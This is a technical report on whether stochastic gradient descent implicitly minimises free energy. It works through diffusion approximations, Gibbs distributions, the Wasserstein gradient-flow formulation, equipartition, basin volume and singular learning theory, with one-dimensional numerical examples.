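# Implicit regularisation of SGD as entropy maximisation: the variational argument and its assumptions

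## From SGD updates to a distribution over weights

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and its variants are the standard methods for training neural networks. SGD changes a network's adjustable numbers, called weights, in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network fits its training data. It estimates the direction of each step from a small random sample of the data, and the steps are noisy because the sample changes each time. If the step size stays fixed, the weights approach a minimum of the loss and then generally keep moving around near it, as Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) describe in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. In the long run, the share of time the weights spend in each region becomes stable, and these shares form a distribution over weights.

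A well-known claim is that SGD arrives at the distribution over weights that minimises expected loss minus T times entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, and T is a temperature that grows with the step size. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles*, proved a version in which another function may replace the training loss. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, proposed the version with the training loss itself as a hypothesis. They borrowed its form from thermodynamics, where a system at fixed temperature and volume minimises its energy minus temperature times entropy.

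The claim is attractive because it would explain why noisy training finds networks that generalise, meaning that they do well on data outside the training set. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and some of those fits are useless on other data. Practitioners often steer training with a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that, for example, penalises large weights. An entropy term would have a similar effect by favouring large regions of good weights over isolated ones. This regularisation is called implicit because nobody writes the term into the loss. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that the learning rate with the best test accuracy is often larger than the one with the lowest training loss, which bounds on the speed of convergence cannot explain. They offer a competing explanation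 that uses a modified loss penalising large mini-batch gradients instead of entropy.

### The update and its noise

Let w be the vector of weights and Lᵢ(w) the loss on training example i. The training loss L(w) is the average of Lᵢ(w) over all N examples. Its gradient ∇L(w) is the vector of slopes, one for each weight, and points in the direction of steepest increase. Computing it exactly takes a pass through the whole dataset. SGD instead draws a mini-batch of B examples, averages their gradients into an estimate g(w), and updates the weights by

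wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η g(wₖ),

where η is the learning rate. The estimate is right on average, since its mean over all possible mini-batches is ∇L(w). What matters here is how much it scatters around that mean.

Consider one randomly chosen example. Its gradient has mean ∇L(w) and covariance

D(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ(w) ∇Lᵢ(w)ᵀ − ∇L(w) ∇L(w)ᵀ.

This is the diffusion matrix D(w). Its diagonal entries are the variances of the single-example gradient's components, and its off-diagonal entries are the covariances between components. If SGD samples with replacement, the B draws are independent. Covariances of independent vectors add, so the sum of the B gradients has covariance B·D(w). Dividing the sum by B divides the covariance by B², so the mini-batch gradient has covariance D(w)/B. D(w) depends on the data, the architecture and the current weights, but not on η or B.

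Sampling without replacement changes the result slightly, because a batch that cannot contain the same example twice represents the dataset a little better. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give the correction as a factor of 1 − B/N. With 128 examples out of 50,000, the factor is 0.997. The correction matters only when the batch is a sizeable part of the dataset, and at B = N the noise is gone. Practical training usually goes through the whole dataset before it reuses any example, so successive batches are not independent. Perko (2025), in *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization*, notes that the usual continuous-time theory does not cover this case.

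### A continuous-time model

Long-run distributions are hard to compute for a discrete update on a complicated loss. The usual approach is to replace SGD with a process in continuous time,

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(2T D(w)) dW.

The first term on the right is the drift, which on its own would move the weights smoothly downhill. The second term adds Brownian motion W, a random path whose change over any time interval is Gaussian, with mean zero and, in each coordinate, variance equal to the interval's length. The square root is a matrix square root, which gives the random pushes the same shape as the mini-batch noise.

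The value of T follows from matching one step of SGD with a short piece of this process, a calculation that Ohzeki (2026), in *Nonreversible Gauge Fields in Fokker–Planck Dynamics*, sets out line by line. One SGD step moves the weights by −η∇L(w) on average. If one step corresponds to a time η, the drift produces the same average movement, so the means agree. Next come the covariances. The step multiplies the mini-batch gradient by η and therefore its covariance by η², giving η²D(w)/B. Over a time η the continuous process accumulates a covariance of 2T D(w)·η. The two are equal when

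2Tη = η²/B, so T = η/(2B).

Adding up the noise over one unit of time gives the same relation. That unit contains 1/η steps, and each step adds η²D/B of covariance, so the total is ηD/B, or 2TD. A larger learning rate means fewer steps per unit of time, but the covariance each step adds grows as η². The total covariance per unit time therefore grows in proportion to η, and doubling the batch size halves it.

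Authors define temperature differently. This report follows Chaudhari and Soatto, who use η/(2B) and keep the size of the gradient noise in D. Ohzeki's effective temperature also includes the variance of the gradients. The two definitions agree when that variance is 1.

Matching means and covariances is a heuristic, which Li, Tai and E (2018) made rigorous in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, under regularity conditions on the loss and the noise. They proved a weak approximation, meaning that for any sufficiently smooth function of the weights that grows no faster than a polynomial, its averages under SGD and under the continuous process differ by at most a constant times η over a fixed stretch of time. Individual paths need not resemble each other, and the noise in a single SGD step need not be Gaussian. This kind of guarantee suits a claim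 about distributions, but it covers only a finite time, and Perko points out that noiseless descent already achieves the same order of accuracy.

### The equation for the density

Imagine a very large number of training runs that differ only in their random mini-batches. At time t their weights form a cloud in weight space, and ρ(w, t) is the density of that cloud. For the continuous model the density obeys the Fokker–Planck equation,

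∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇L) + T Σᵢⱼ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼ(Dᵢⱼ ρ).

The first term on the right comes from the drift. Each run moves downhill with velocity −∇L, and the term gives the resulting net inflow of probability at each location. Without noise, the density would collapse onto the minima of the loss. The second term comes from the noise. When D is the identity matrix, it reduces to T∇²ρ, the same expression that describes heat spreading through a solid. It lowers the density at its peaks and raises it in its troughs. T sets the strength of this spreading relative to the drift.

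A stationary distribution is a density that the equation leaves unchanged, so that ∂ρ/∂t = 0. The weights in individual runs still change, but runs arrive at each point in weight space at the same rate as they leave it.

Three more definitions complete the vocabulary. The entropy of a density is

S(ρ) = −∫ ρ(w) log ρ(w) dw.

The entropy of a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance v is ½ log(2πe v), so doubling the standard deviation raises the entropy by log 2, about 0.69. Unlike the entropy of a dice throw, this entropy is negative when the distribution is narrow enough, but only differences in entropy matter here.

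The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two densities:

KL(ρ‖π) = ∫ ρ(w) log(ρ(w)/π(w)) dw.

It is zero when ρ and π are the same distribution and positive otherwise. Exchanging ρ and π generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

Finally, the Gibbs distribution for the loss L at temperature T is

π(w) = exp(−L(w)/T)/Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−L(w)/T) dw.

The constant Z, the partition function, makes the total probability equal to 1. At a given T, the ratio of the densities at two points depends only on the difference in their losses. At T = 0.005, a point whose loss is higher by 0.005 has a density smaller by a factor of e, about 2.7. If its loss is higher by 0.05, the factor is about 22,000. Raising T reduces these factors and spreads the distribution out.

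The Gibbs distribution is stationary under the continuous model when D is the identity. In the Fokker–Planck equation, the flow of probability is −ρ∇L from the drift plus −T∇ρ from the noise. The Gibbs density π satisfies ∇π = −π∇L/T, so when ρ = π the noise contributes a flow of +π∇L, which cancels the drift at every point. If D is c times the identity, the same calculation holds with cT in place of T. The Gibbs distribution is also the density that minimises expected loss minus T times entropy, and this property connects the diffusion result to the claim about SGD.

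### A worked example in one dimension

A loss with a single weight w illustrates this numerically. Half the examples in the dataset are +1 and half are −1, and the loss on example x is (w − x)²/2. The average over the dataset is w²/2 plus a constant that does not affect training, so this is the quadratic loss L = hw²/2 with curvature h = 1. The single-example gradient is w − 1 or w + 1 with equal probability, so its mean is w and its variance is 1 for every w, which gives D = 1. With η = 0.1 and B = 10, the temperature is T = 0.1/20 = 0.005.

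The continuous model for this problem is dw = −w dt + 0.1 dW, which probabilists call an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Let v be the variance of w around the minimum at zero. The drift shrinks every deviation at rate h, and so it shrinks the variance at rate 2h, while the noise adds variance at rate 2T:

dv/dt = −2hv + 2T.

The two effects balance at v = T/h = 0.005, a standard deviation of about 0.07. The Gibbs density has the same variance, because exp(−hw²/(2T)) is a Gaussian with variance T/h. Its entropy is about −1.23, and the expected loss is hv/2 = 0.0025 above the minimum.

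SGD itself can be solved exactly here. One update is

wₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)wₖ − ηξₖ = 0.9wₖ − 0.1ξₖ,

where ξₖ is the mini-batch noise, with variance 1/B = 0.1. Since the noise is independent of the current weight, the variances add:

vₖ₊₁ = 0.81vₖ + 0.001.

A run that starts at the minimum has variance 0.001 after one step and 0.00181 after two, and comes within 1% of its final variance after 22 steps. The final variance solves v = 0.81v + 0.001, so v = 0.001/0.19 ≈ 0.00526.

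The continuous model's stationary variance is therefore about 5% too low, because the model drops the last term of (1 − ηh)² = 1 − 2ηh + η²h². This changes the factor from 0.81 to 0.80 and gives a variance of 0.001/0.20 = 0.005. If both stationary distributions are treated as Gaussian, the KL divergence of the discrete one from the continuous one is only about 0.0007.

For general values the discrete variance is η/[Bh(2 − ηh)] when the gradient variance is 1. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) states this one-dimensional formula, and *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) derives the version for many weights. That derivation needs the noise to have a finite covariance but not to be Gaussian, so it covers this example, where the mean of ten numbers that are each +1 or −1 can take only eleven values.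 The formula also shows that the error is only 5% because ηh is small. It grows with ηh, and at ηh = 2 the discrete variance becomes infinite while the continuous model still gives a finite one.

In the example, raising the batch size from 10 to 40 cuts T to 0.00125. In the continuous model, this halves the standard deviation and lowers the entropy by log 2. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.025 at the original batch size gives the same T, and so the same stationary distribution in that model. For actual SGD, the variance is 0.00132 with the larger batch and 0.00127 with the smaller learning rate. These differ slightly because the learning rate has an effect beyond the ratio η/B, which T does not capture.

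### The premises

The quadratic example is favourable because ηh is small, Z is finite, the noise has the same variance at every w, and SGD reaches the stationary distribution within a few dozen steps. For a deep network, each of these conditions is a substantive assumption.

- The diffusion model has to describe SGD at the learning rates that people actually use. This is in dispute. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026), for instance, argues that the gap between the discrete process and its continuous approximation is more than a matter of interpretation.
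- The density has to be normalisable. If exp(−L/T) has an infinite integral over weight space, there is no Gibbs distribution for training to reach. Chaudhari and Soatto confine the weights to a bounded region, or else require the loss to grow without limit far from the origin, and they assume outright that a unique stationary distribution exists.
- The noise has to be suitable. The cancellation that made the Gibbs distribution stationary used a D equal to a constant times the identity. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) accordingly reserves the Gibbs form for special cases such as approximately isotropic noise. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, list isotropy as an assumption in its own right, separate from Gaussian noise and from the continuous-time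 approximation.
- Training has to last long enough for the distribution of weights to come close to the stationary one. Chaudhari and Soatto acknowledge that in practice deep networks train for only a few passes through the data.

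## Why a Gibbs distribution minimises expected loss minus entropy

The argument is simplest for isotropic noise, so let D be the identity matrix. In general, a different function replaces the loss, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues credit Chaudhari and Soatto with showing that it coincides with the loss only when the noise is isotropic.

### The only stationary density

Since ∇ρ = ρ∇log ρ, the drift and noise terms of the Fokker–Planck equation combine into one:

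∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇ψ), with ψ = L + T log ρ.

Probability therefore moves through weight space with velocity −∇ψ. For the Gibbs density π, log π = −L/T − log Z, so ψ equals −T log Z at every w and the velocity is zero. Drift and noise cancel, which makes π stationary.

No other density is stationary. Yao and Zhang (2026), in *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching*, show this with one integration by parts. Suppose ρ is positive and stationary, so that ∇·(ρ∇ψ) = 0. Then

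∫ ρ|∇ψ|² dw = −∫ ψ ∇·(ρ∇ψ) dw = 0.

The integral on the left is zero only if ∇ψ = 0 everywhere. So L + T log ρ is constant, and solving for ρ gives the Gibbs density. The step assumes ρ falls off fast enough at large w for the boundary terms to vanish.

### The variational principle

The free energy of a density ρ is its expected loss minus T times its entropy:

F(ρ) = ∫ L(w)ρ(w) dw − T S(ρ).

To find its minimum, write out the KL divergence of ρ from the Gibbs density:

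KL(ρ‖π) = ∫ ρ log ρ dw − ∫ ρ log π dw = −S(ρ) + (1/T) ∫ Lρ dw + log Z.

Multiplying by T and rearranging gives

F(ρ) = T KL(ρ‖π) − T log Z.

The last term does not depend on ρ, and the KL divergence is zero for ρ = π and positive for every other density. The Gibbs density is therefore the unique minimiser, and the minimum is −T log Z. *Gradient Flows as Optimal Controlled Evolutions* (Chen, Georgiou and Pavon, 2025) calls the principle a "trivial consequence" of this identity.

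The only outside result the proof uses is that the KL divergence is never negative. *Energies, gradient flows, and large deviations* (Peletier, 2012) derives this by setting f = ρ/π and writing the divergence as ∫ (f log f − f + 1)π dw. The two extra terms cancel because ρ and π both integrate to 1. The function s log s − s + 1 is zero at s = 1 and positive elsewhere, so the integral is never negative and is zero only when ρ = π.

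Z must be finite for the proof to hold, but the loss need not be convex. Free energy is strictly convex in ρ because expected loss is linear in ρ and entropy is strictly concave. Exactly one distribution therefore minimises it, even if L has many minima and saddle points as a function of the weights.

The quadratic example from the previous section, L = w²/2 with T = 0.005, shows the trade-off. These are the values for three Gaussians centred on the minimum:

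| Variance | Expected loss | Entropy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00125 | 0.0006 | −1.92 | 0.0102 |
| 0.005 | 0.0025 | −1.23 | 0.0087 |
| 0.02 | 0.0100 | −0.54 | 0.0127 |

The Gibbs density is the Gaussian with variance 0.005. Halving its standard deviation reduces the expected loss by 0.0019, but the lower entropy adds 0.0035 to the objective. Doubling it increases the expected loss by 0.0075, and the higher entropy subtracts only 0.0035.

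A density ρ that nearly minimises free energy is also close to the Gibbs density π. The KL divergence of ρ from π is the gap in free energy divided by T. By the Csiszár–Kullback–Pinsker inequality, which Peletier states, the probabilities of any region under ρ and π differ by at most √(KL/2). At T = 0.005, a free energy within 0.0001 of the minimum means a KL divergence of at most 0.02, so the probabilities differ by at most 0.1. For the same gap, the guarantee is weaker at lower T.

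As Peletier points out, this kind of entropy depends on the choice of coordinates. Describing a positive weight w by u = log w subtracts the average of log w from the entropy. That average differs from one distribution to another, so minimising expected loss minus T times the entropy of u gives a different distribution. Here the diffusion model determines which entropy to use, namely the one for the coordinates in which the noise is isotropic.

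*A variational approach to sampling in diffusion processes* (2024) avoids this ambiguity by measuring spread relative to a reference probability distribution P, with KL(ρ‖P) in place of −S(ρ). The minimiser then has density proportional to exp(−L/T) relative to P. If the loss is non-negative, the normalising constant is at most 1, so it cannot diverge. It can diverge when the reference is ordinary volume, as isotropic noise implies, because the total volume is infinite.

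### Maximum entropy at a fixed expected loss

The phrase "entropy maximisation" refers to a corollary that the Gibbs density π has the greatest entropy of all densities with the same expected loss. Let ρ be any such density. Since F(π) ≤ F(ρ) and the loss terms are equal, −T S(π) ≤ −T S(ρ), and therefore S(π) ≥ S(ρ). *A Finite-State Gibbs Construction from a Recognition Cost* (2026) uses the same argument for systems with finitely many states.

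In the quadratic example, a uniform distribution between −0.122 and 0.122 has the same expected loss as the Gaussian Gibbs density, 0.0025. Its entropy is lower, at −1.41 compared with −1.23 for the Gibbs density.

Without the condition on expected loss, entropy has no maximum, because a distribution over an unbounded space can always spread out further. Noisy training therefore maximises entropy only at a level of expected loss that the temperature determines.

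Peletier likens temperature to an exchange rate. Along the family of Gibbs distributions, a small increase in expected loss raises entropy by that amount divided by T. At T = 0.005, an extra 0.0001 of expected loss raises entropy by 0.02. At lower temperatures, the same gain in entropy requires a smaller increase in loss, but entropy also has less weight in F, and the distribution contracts. Sadrtdinov and colleagues note that at zero temperature, minimising F means minimising only the loss, as in gradient descent without noise.

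### Free energy falls during training

So far the principle describes only the end state. It also has a version for the journey there. Let ρ change according to the Fokker–Planck equation. Then

dF/dt = ∫ (L + T log ρ + T) ∂ρ/∂t dw.

The final T in the bracket contributes nothing, because total probability stays at 1. What remains in the bracket is ψ. Inserting the equation for ∂ρ/∂t and integrating by parts gives

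dF/dt = ∫ ψ ∇·(ρ∇ψ) dw = −∫ ρ|∇ψ|² dw ≤ 0.

Free energy falls at a rate equal to the mean squared velocity of the probability, and stops falling only at the Gibbs density. Noiseless descent obeys a similar formula, dL/dt = −|∇L|². When a Gibbs density π exists, the rate also equals T² times the relative Fisher information, ∫ ρ|∇log(ρ/π)|² dw.

Expected loss can rise while free energy falls. Suppose many runs on the quadratic example have settled at batch size 40, where T = 0.00125, and the batch size then drops to 10. The temperature rises to 0.005, and the variance of the weights grows from 0.00125 to 0.005. Expected loss quadruples, from 0.0006 to 0.0025, while the free energy at the new temperature falls from 0.0102 to 0.0087. A rising training loss is therefore compatible with the theory. The formula guarantees the direction of change in free energy, but not its speed.

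### Steepest descent and the Wasserstein metric

A quantity can fall along every solution of an equation without being the one that drives it. Steepest descent means the greatest decrease per unit of distance moved, so it is defined only once a distance between densities is chosen. Peletier lists five functions for which the pure diffusion equation ∂ρ/∂t = ∇²ρ is a steepest descent, each with its own distance. One is ∫ ρ² dw, which is not an entropy in the present sense.

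Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto (1999), in *The Variational Formulation of the Fokker-Planck Equation*, identified the distance that goes with free energy. It is the Wasserstein metric W, whose square is

W(ρ₀, ρ₁)² = inf ∫ |x − y|² p(dx, dy).

The infimum runs over all joint distributions p of a pair (x, y) in which x has density ρ₀ and y has density ρ₁. Each p is a plan that specifies how much probability to move from x to y. If ρ₀ is a pile of sand and ρ₁ a hole of the same volume, W² is the smallest mean squared distance the grains can travel to fill the hole. Both densities must have finite second moments. For two Gaussians on a line with the same mean, the best plan stretches one into the other, and W is the difference between their standard deviations.

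The authors build the descent out of small time steps of length τ. Given the density ρₖ₋₁, the next density ρₖ is the one that minimises

½ W(ρₖ₋₁, ρ)² + τ F(ρ).

The first term penalises large moves and the second penalises high free energy. For a single point in ordinary space, the same scheme minimises ½|w − wₖ₋₁|² + τL(w) over w. Setting the gradient of this objective to zero gives wₖ = wₖ₋₁ − τ∇L(wₖ), which is gradient descent with the gradient of L evaluated at the new point.

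For densities, Santambrogio, in *Optimal transport methods for parabolic diffusion equations*, works out the corresponding condition. Suppose the best plan brings the probability now at x from the point M(x). A small rearrangement of probability changes F at a rate that ψ determines, and changes ½W² at a rate determined by a function φ with ∇φ(x) = x − M(x). At the minimum these effects cancel, so τψ + φ is constant and

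(x − M(x))/τ = −∇L(x) − T∇log ρₖ(x).

The left side is displacement divided by time and the right side is the velocity −∇ψ from the Fokker–Planck equation, so the scheme recovers that equation as τ shrinks.

In the quadratic example every step turns one Gaussian into another, and the problem reduces to finding the new standard deviation s. Starting from s₀, the step minimises ½(s − s₀)² + τ(s²/2 − T log s), which requires

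s − s₀ = τ(T/s − s).

For s₀ = 0.0354, T = 0.005 and τ = 0.1, the solution is s = 0.0428. Free energy falls from 0.0102 to 0.0096. The exact Fokker–Planck solution reaches a standard deviation of 0.0439 after the same time, and shorter steps close the gap.

Peletier gives a probabilistic reason for pairing entropy with this distance, using n independent particles that start with distribution ρ₀ and move by Brownian motion with no loss acting on them. The probability of finding them distributed as ρ after a short time τ behaves like exp(−nI). Under some technical restrictions, I is approximately W(ρ₀, ρ)²/(4τ) plus half the drop in entropy from ρ₀ to ρ. Apart from a constant factor and a constant term, this expression is what the scheme minimises for pure diffusion at T = 1, so each step selects the most likely new distribution. Independent training runs on a flat part of the loss would behave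 like these particles.

### The conditions of the theorem

Jordan and colleagues state their result for a potential Ψ, which here is the loss L. They require three things of it:

- Ψ is smooth, in the sense of having derivatives of every order.
- Ψ is non-negative.
- There is a finite constant C with |∇Ψ| ≤ C(Ψ + 1) everywhere.

The theorem applies when the initial density has a finite second moment and finite free energy. As τ goes to zero, the densities from the scheme then converge weakly at every time to the unique solution of the Fokker–Planck equation.

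The inequality limits how steep the potential can be relative to its value. It allows growth up to an exponential rate, so every non-negative polynomial loss in one weight satisfies it. For example, C = 1 is enough for L = w²/2. A potential such as exp(w²) violates it. The inequality sets no minimum rate of growth, so even a constant potential satisfies it, with C = 0.

Jordan and colleagues also need a finite Z for the Gibbs density, but not for steepest descent. They stress that free energy keeps decreasing even when no Gibbs density exists, and give pure diffusion as an example. When L is constant, the weights follow Brownian motion. If they start close together, their variance in each coordinate soon approaches 2Tt, so their entropy grows without limit and F falls towards minus infinity without reaching a minimum. In one dimension at T = 0.005, each doubling of the elapsed time lowers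 F by about 0.0017.

Each step of the scheme still has a solution, because W² grows faster than entropy when a density spreads out. The theorem proves only that the density's free energy decreases, and leaves open whether the density converges to a minimiser.

Dolbeault (1997), in *Free Energy and Solutions of the Vlasov-Poisson-Fokker-Planck System*, proves that, as with pure diffusion, the infimum of free energy is minus infinity whenever exp(−L/T) has a finite integral over every bounded region but an infinite integral overall. The idea is to confine the weights to a bounded region, where the lowest possible free energy is −T log of the integral of exp(−L/T) over that region. As the region expands, the integral diverges, so this minimum decreases without bound.

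Whether a Gibbs density exists can depend on the temperature. Dolbeault considers a potential that grows like log|w| in N dimensions. Far from the origin, exp(−L/T) then behaves like |w| to the power −1/T, and its integral is finite only for T < 1/N. A Gibbs density therefore exists below that temperature. Above it, the loss has none, as is also the case for some neural networks.

### Equipartition and the cost of isotropic noise

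When the Gibbs density does exist, the expected loss under it can be surprisingly high. Take a quadratic loss in d directions,

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ hᵢwᵢ², with every hᵢ > 0.

The Gibbs density is a product of Gaussians, and the variance in direction i is T/hᵢ. The expected loss from that direction is ½hᵢ · T/hᵢ = T/2. The curvature cancels: in a steep direction the weights stay close to the minimum, in a shallow one they wander further, and both cost the same. Physicists call this equipartition. The total is

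expected excess loss = dT/2.

*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) derives the same result approximately for SGD itself, as Nσ²η/4, where N is the number of directions and σ² is the mini-batch gradient variance. This equals NT/2 when σ² = 1/B. The discrete variance formula from the previous section corrects the approximation, giving a loss of T/(2 − ηhᵢ) in direction i. This is slightly above T/2 when ηhᵢ is small and much larger when ηhᵢ approaches 2.

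A network with a million weights, trained at η = 0.1 and B = 50, has T = 0.001. The formula predicts an excess loss of 1,000,000 × 0.001/2 = 500. For comparison, a classifier that gives equal probability to each of 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy loss of 6.9.

The standard deviation of the loss under this Gibbs density is T√(d/2), about 0.7, so practically every run would have a loss within a few units of the average, 500. The density is highest at the minimum, where the loss is zero, but the region near the minimum has so little volume in a million dimensions that it holds almost no probability.

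*Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (2025) reports a milder version for linear regression with a penalty of strength α on the squared weights. The noise then adds T/2 times the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), where λᵢ is the curvature of the training loss in direction i. Directions with λᵢ much smaller than α add almost nothing, so the sum, which acts as an effective number of directions, can be far below d. In general it can be as large as d, and the paper's condition for the noise to do little harm is that d is much smaller than 1/T. The million-weight example does not meet this condition, because d is 1,000 times 1/T.

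The excess loss of 500 assumes that the gradient noise has variance 1 in each of a million directions, which makes the noise in a single example's gradient about 1,000 units long at every w. For isotropic noise to give an excess loss of 0.1 at the same learning rate and batch size, its variance would have to be 0.0002 in each direction. Networks routinely train to a small loss at ordinary settings, so either their total noise is far weaker than the example assumes, the quadratic model fails, or training ends long before the weights have spread out in every direction.

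## Why the entropy term is read as regularisation

The free-energy theorem describes a distribution over weights, whereas regularisation concerns how well a trained network does on new data. Three claims connect them: minimising free energy favours large-volume regions of weight space, wide basins have large volumes, and networks in wide basins generalise better. A basin is the region around a minimum where the loss stays low, and it is wide if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away. Only the first claim follows from the theorem.

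### Two basins

A loss might have two minima, one with a loss of 0.10 in a narrow basin and one with a loss of 0.11 in a wide basin. The curvature in ten directions is 100 in the narrow basin and 1 in the wide one. The basins are alike in all other directions.

The Gibbs probability of a basin is proportional to the integral of exp(−L/T) over it. For a quadratic basin with lowest loss L₀ and curvatures hᵢ, this integral is

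exp(−L₀/T) · Πᵢ √(2πT/hᵢ).

The first factor reflects the depth of the basin and the product reflects its volume. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, use the same kind of formula to argue that a wide, shallow minimum can outweigh a deeper, narrow one. Here the probability of the wide basin divided by that of the narrow basin is

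exp(−0.01/T) × 100^(10/2) = exp(−0.01/T) × 10¹⁰.

At T = 0.001, the probability density peaks at the bottom of the narrow basin, where it is about 22,000 times as high as at the bottom of the wide basin. But the weights spread ten times as far in each of ten directions in the wide basin, so it has 10¹⁰ times the volume and holds about 450,000 times as much probability.

| Temperature | Batch size at η = 0.002 | Wide-to-narrow probability ratio |
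|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 450,000 |
| 0.0005 | 2 | 21 |
| 0.00033 | 3 | 0.0009 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 4 × 10⁻³⁴ |

Comparing the basins' free energies gives the same answer. By equipartition, the ten directions add 10·T/2 to the expected loss in both basins, so the expected losses still differ by 0.01. The entropies differ by 10 log 10, or about 23. The wide basin therefore has the lower free energy when 23T exceeds 0.01, or T exceeds about 0.00043. If the basins differed in 1,000 directions, this threshold would be 100 times lower, so in a large network entropy could matter even at very low temperatures.

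Chaudhari and Soatto conclude that η/(2B) "should not be small". They also recommend raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, which keeps T constant. They predict that sampling with replacement regularises slightly better because its noise is slightly stronger.

A higher temperature is not always better, because expected loss rises with T. The learning rate also affects stability directly. Above η = 0.02, the product ηh exceeds 2 in the narrow basin, so SGD cannot stay there at any batch size. This instability pushes training towards wide basins independently of entropy, so finding wide minima at high learning rates is weak evidence for the entropy argument.

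### Volume when the Hessian is singular

The Gaussian formula divides by the square root of each curvature, so it fails when a curvature is zero. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is then singular. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen in networks with more parameters than training examples.

For a single weight with loss L = w², the formula correctly gives the integral of exp(−L/T) as √(πT), but it fails for L = w⁴. The curvature of w⁴ at its minimum is zero, so the formula gives infinity, while the true integral is about 1.81 T^(1/4). At T = 0.001 the integrals for w² and w⁴ are 0.056 and 0.32, a ratio of about 6. At T = 0.0001 they are 0.018 and 0.18, a ratio of about 10. This ratio grows without limit as the temperature falls, whereas the ratio of volumes between two quadratic basins stays fixed.

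Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for such models, describes a minimum by how fast the volume around it shrinks. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give its form for small ε:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m is a positive integer called the multiplicity. For the loss w², V is 2√ε and λ is 1/2, while for w⁴, V is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. A quadratic minimum in d directions has λ = d/2 and m = 1, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes λ and m as replacing these values in the general case. A smaller λ means more of the nearby weights have almost the minimum loss.

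When m = 1, the integral of exp(−L/T) over the basin is proportional to exp(−L₀/T) T^λ. Taking −T times its logarithm gives the free energy of the basin:

L₀ + λT log(1/T) + a constant times T.

Differentiating the logarithm of the integral with respect to 1/T shows that the expected excess loss is λT. This generalises the equipartition result, dT/2. The million-weight example in the previous section had an excess loss of 500 because it assumed λ = 500,000. With λ = 1,000 at the same temperature, the excess would be 1. Lau and colleagues use this relation to estimate λ by sampling weights near a trained network at a known temperature and dividing the average rise in loss by that temperature.

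Volume can also influence training along a valley where the loss is constant. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) studies a family of losses that includes L = w₁⁴w₂², which is zero along both axes. On the w₁-axis, the typical spread of w₂ is proportional to 1/w₁², so the valley widens towards the origin. Isotropic noise therefore gives w₁ an average velocity of −2T/w₁, towards the origin. Larsson's heuristic calculation for the low-temperature limit suggests that the weights reach the origin and then stay on the w₂-axis, where λ is 1/4, compared with 1/2 on the w₁-axis.

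Larsson's general result identifies similar dynamics for any non-negative real-analytic loss, meaning one that equals its Taylor series near each point. It does not prove that the noisy process converges to these dynamics. It also excludes networks with non-analytic activation functions such as ReLU, which computes max(0, x).

### The Bayesian reading

Suppose the loss on each example is minus the log of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, as with cross-entropy. The network then assigns probability exp(−N L(w)) to all N correct answers together. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior density over weights is proportional to this probability times the prior, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data. If the prior is uniform, the posterior is the Gibbs distribution at T = 1/N.

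Variational inference finds a posterior by minimising

N ∫ Lρ dw + KL(ρ‖prior)

over distributions ρ. For a uniform prior, the KL divergence is −S(ρ) plus a constant, so dividing by N gives the free energy at T = 1/N. This is why Chaudhari and Soatto describe SGD as variational inference with a uniform prior, though in general for a function other than the training loss. They note that confining the weights to a bounded region makes this prior well defined.

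At other temperatures, the Gibbs distribution is a tempered posterior, in which each example counts 1/(NT) times. With N = 50,000, η = 0.1 and B = 128, T is 0.00039, about 20 times 1/N, so each example has about a twentieth of the influence it has in the ordinary posterior. Matching the ordinary posterior would require η = 2B/N, or about 0.005. These figures assume isotropic gradient noise with variance 1.

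Mandt and colleagues turn this connection into a sampling method. They run SGD at a constant learning rate and choose the rate, the batch size and, optionally, a matrix that rescales the gradient, so as to minimise the KL divergence between the stationary distribution and the posterior. Near a quadratic minimum with Hessian H and constant D, the stationary covariance Σ satisfies

ΣH + HΣ = (η/B) D.

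If D is the identity, the solution is Σ = T H⁻¹. The posterior covariance is H⁻¹/N, so the two agree at T = 1/N. For other choices of D, a single learning rate generally cannot match the posterior in every direction.

The derivation assumes Gaussian noise, small steps, a Hessian whose eigenvalues are all positive, and weights that stay close to one minimum. It therefore supports a Bayesian reading of how the weights spread within a basin, but it does not cover which basin SGD reaches.

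Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, object that neural network minima are often degenerate. They model late training as diffusion through a porous medium and derive a local tempered posterior whose effective temperature depends on λ. Their derivation assumes large batches and replaces the diffusion matrix with a single number.

Singular learning theory does compare basins. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, give the leading terms of a basin's Bayesian free energy as

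N L₀ + λ log N.

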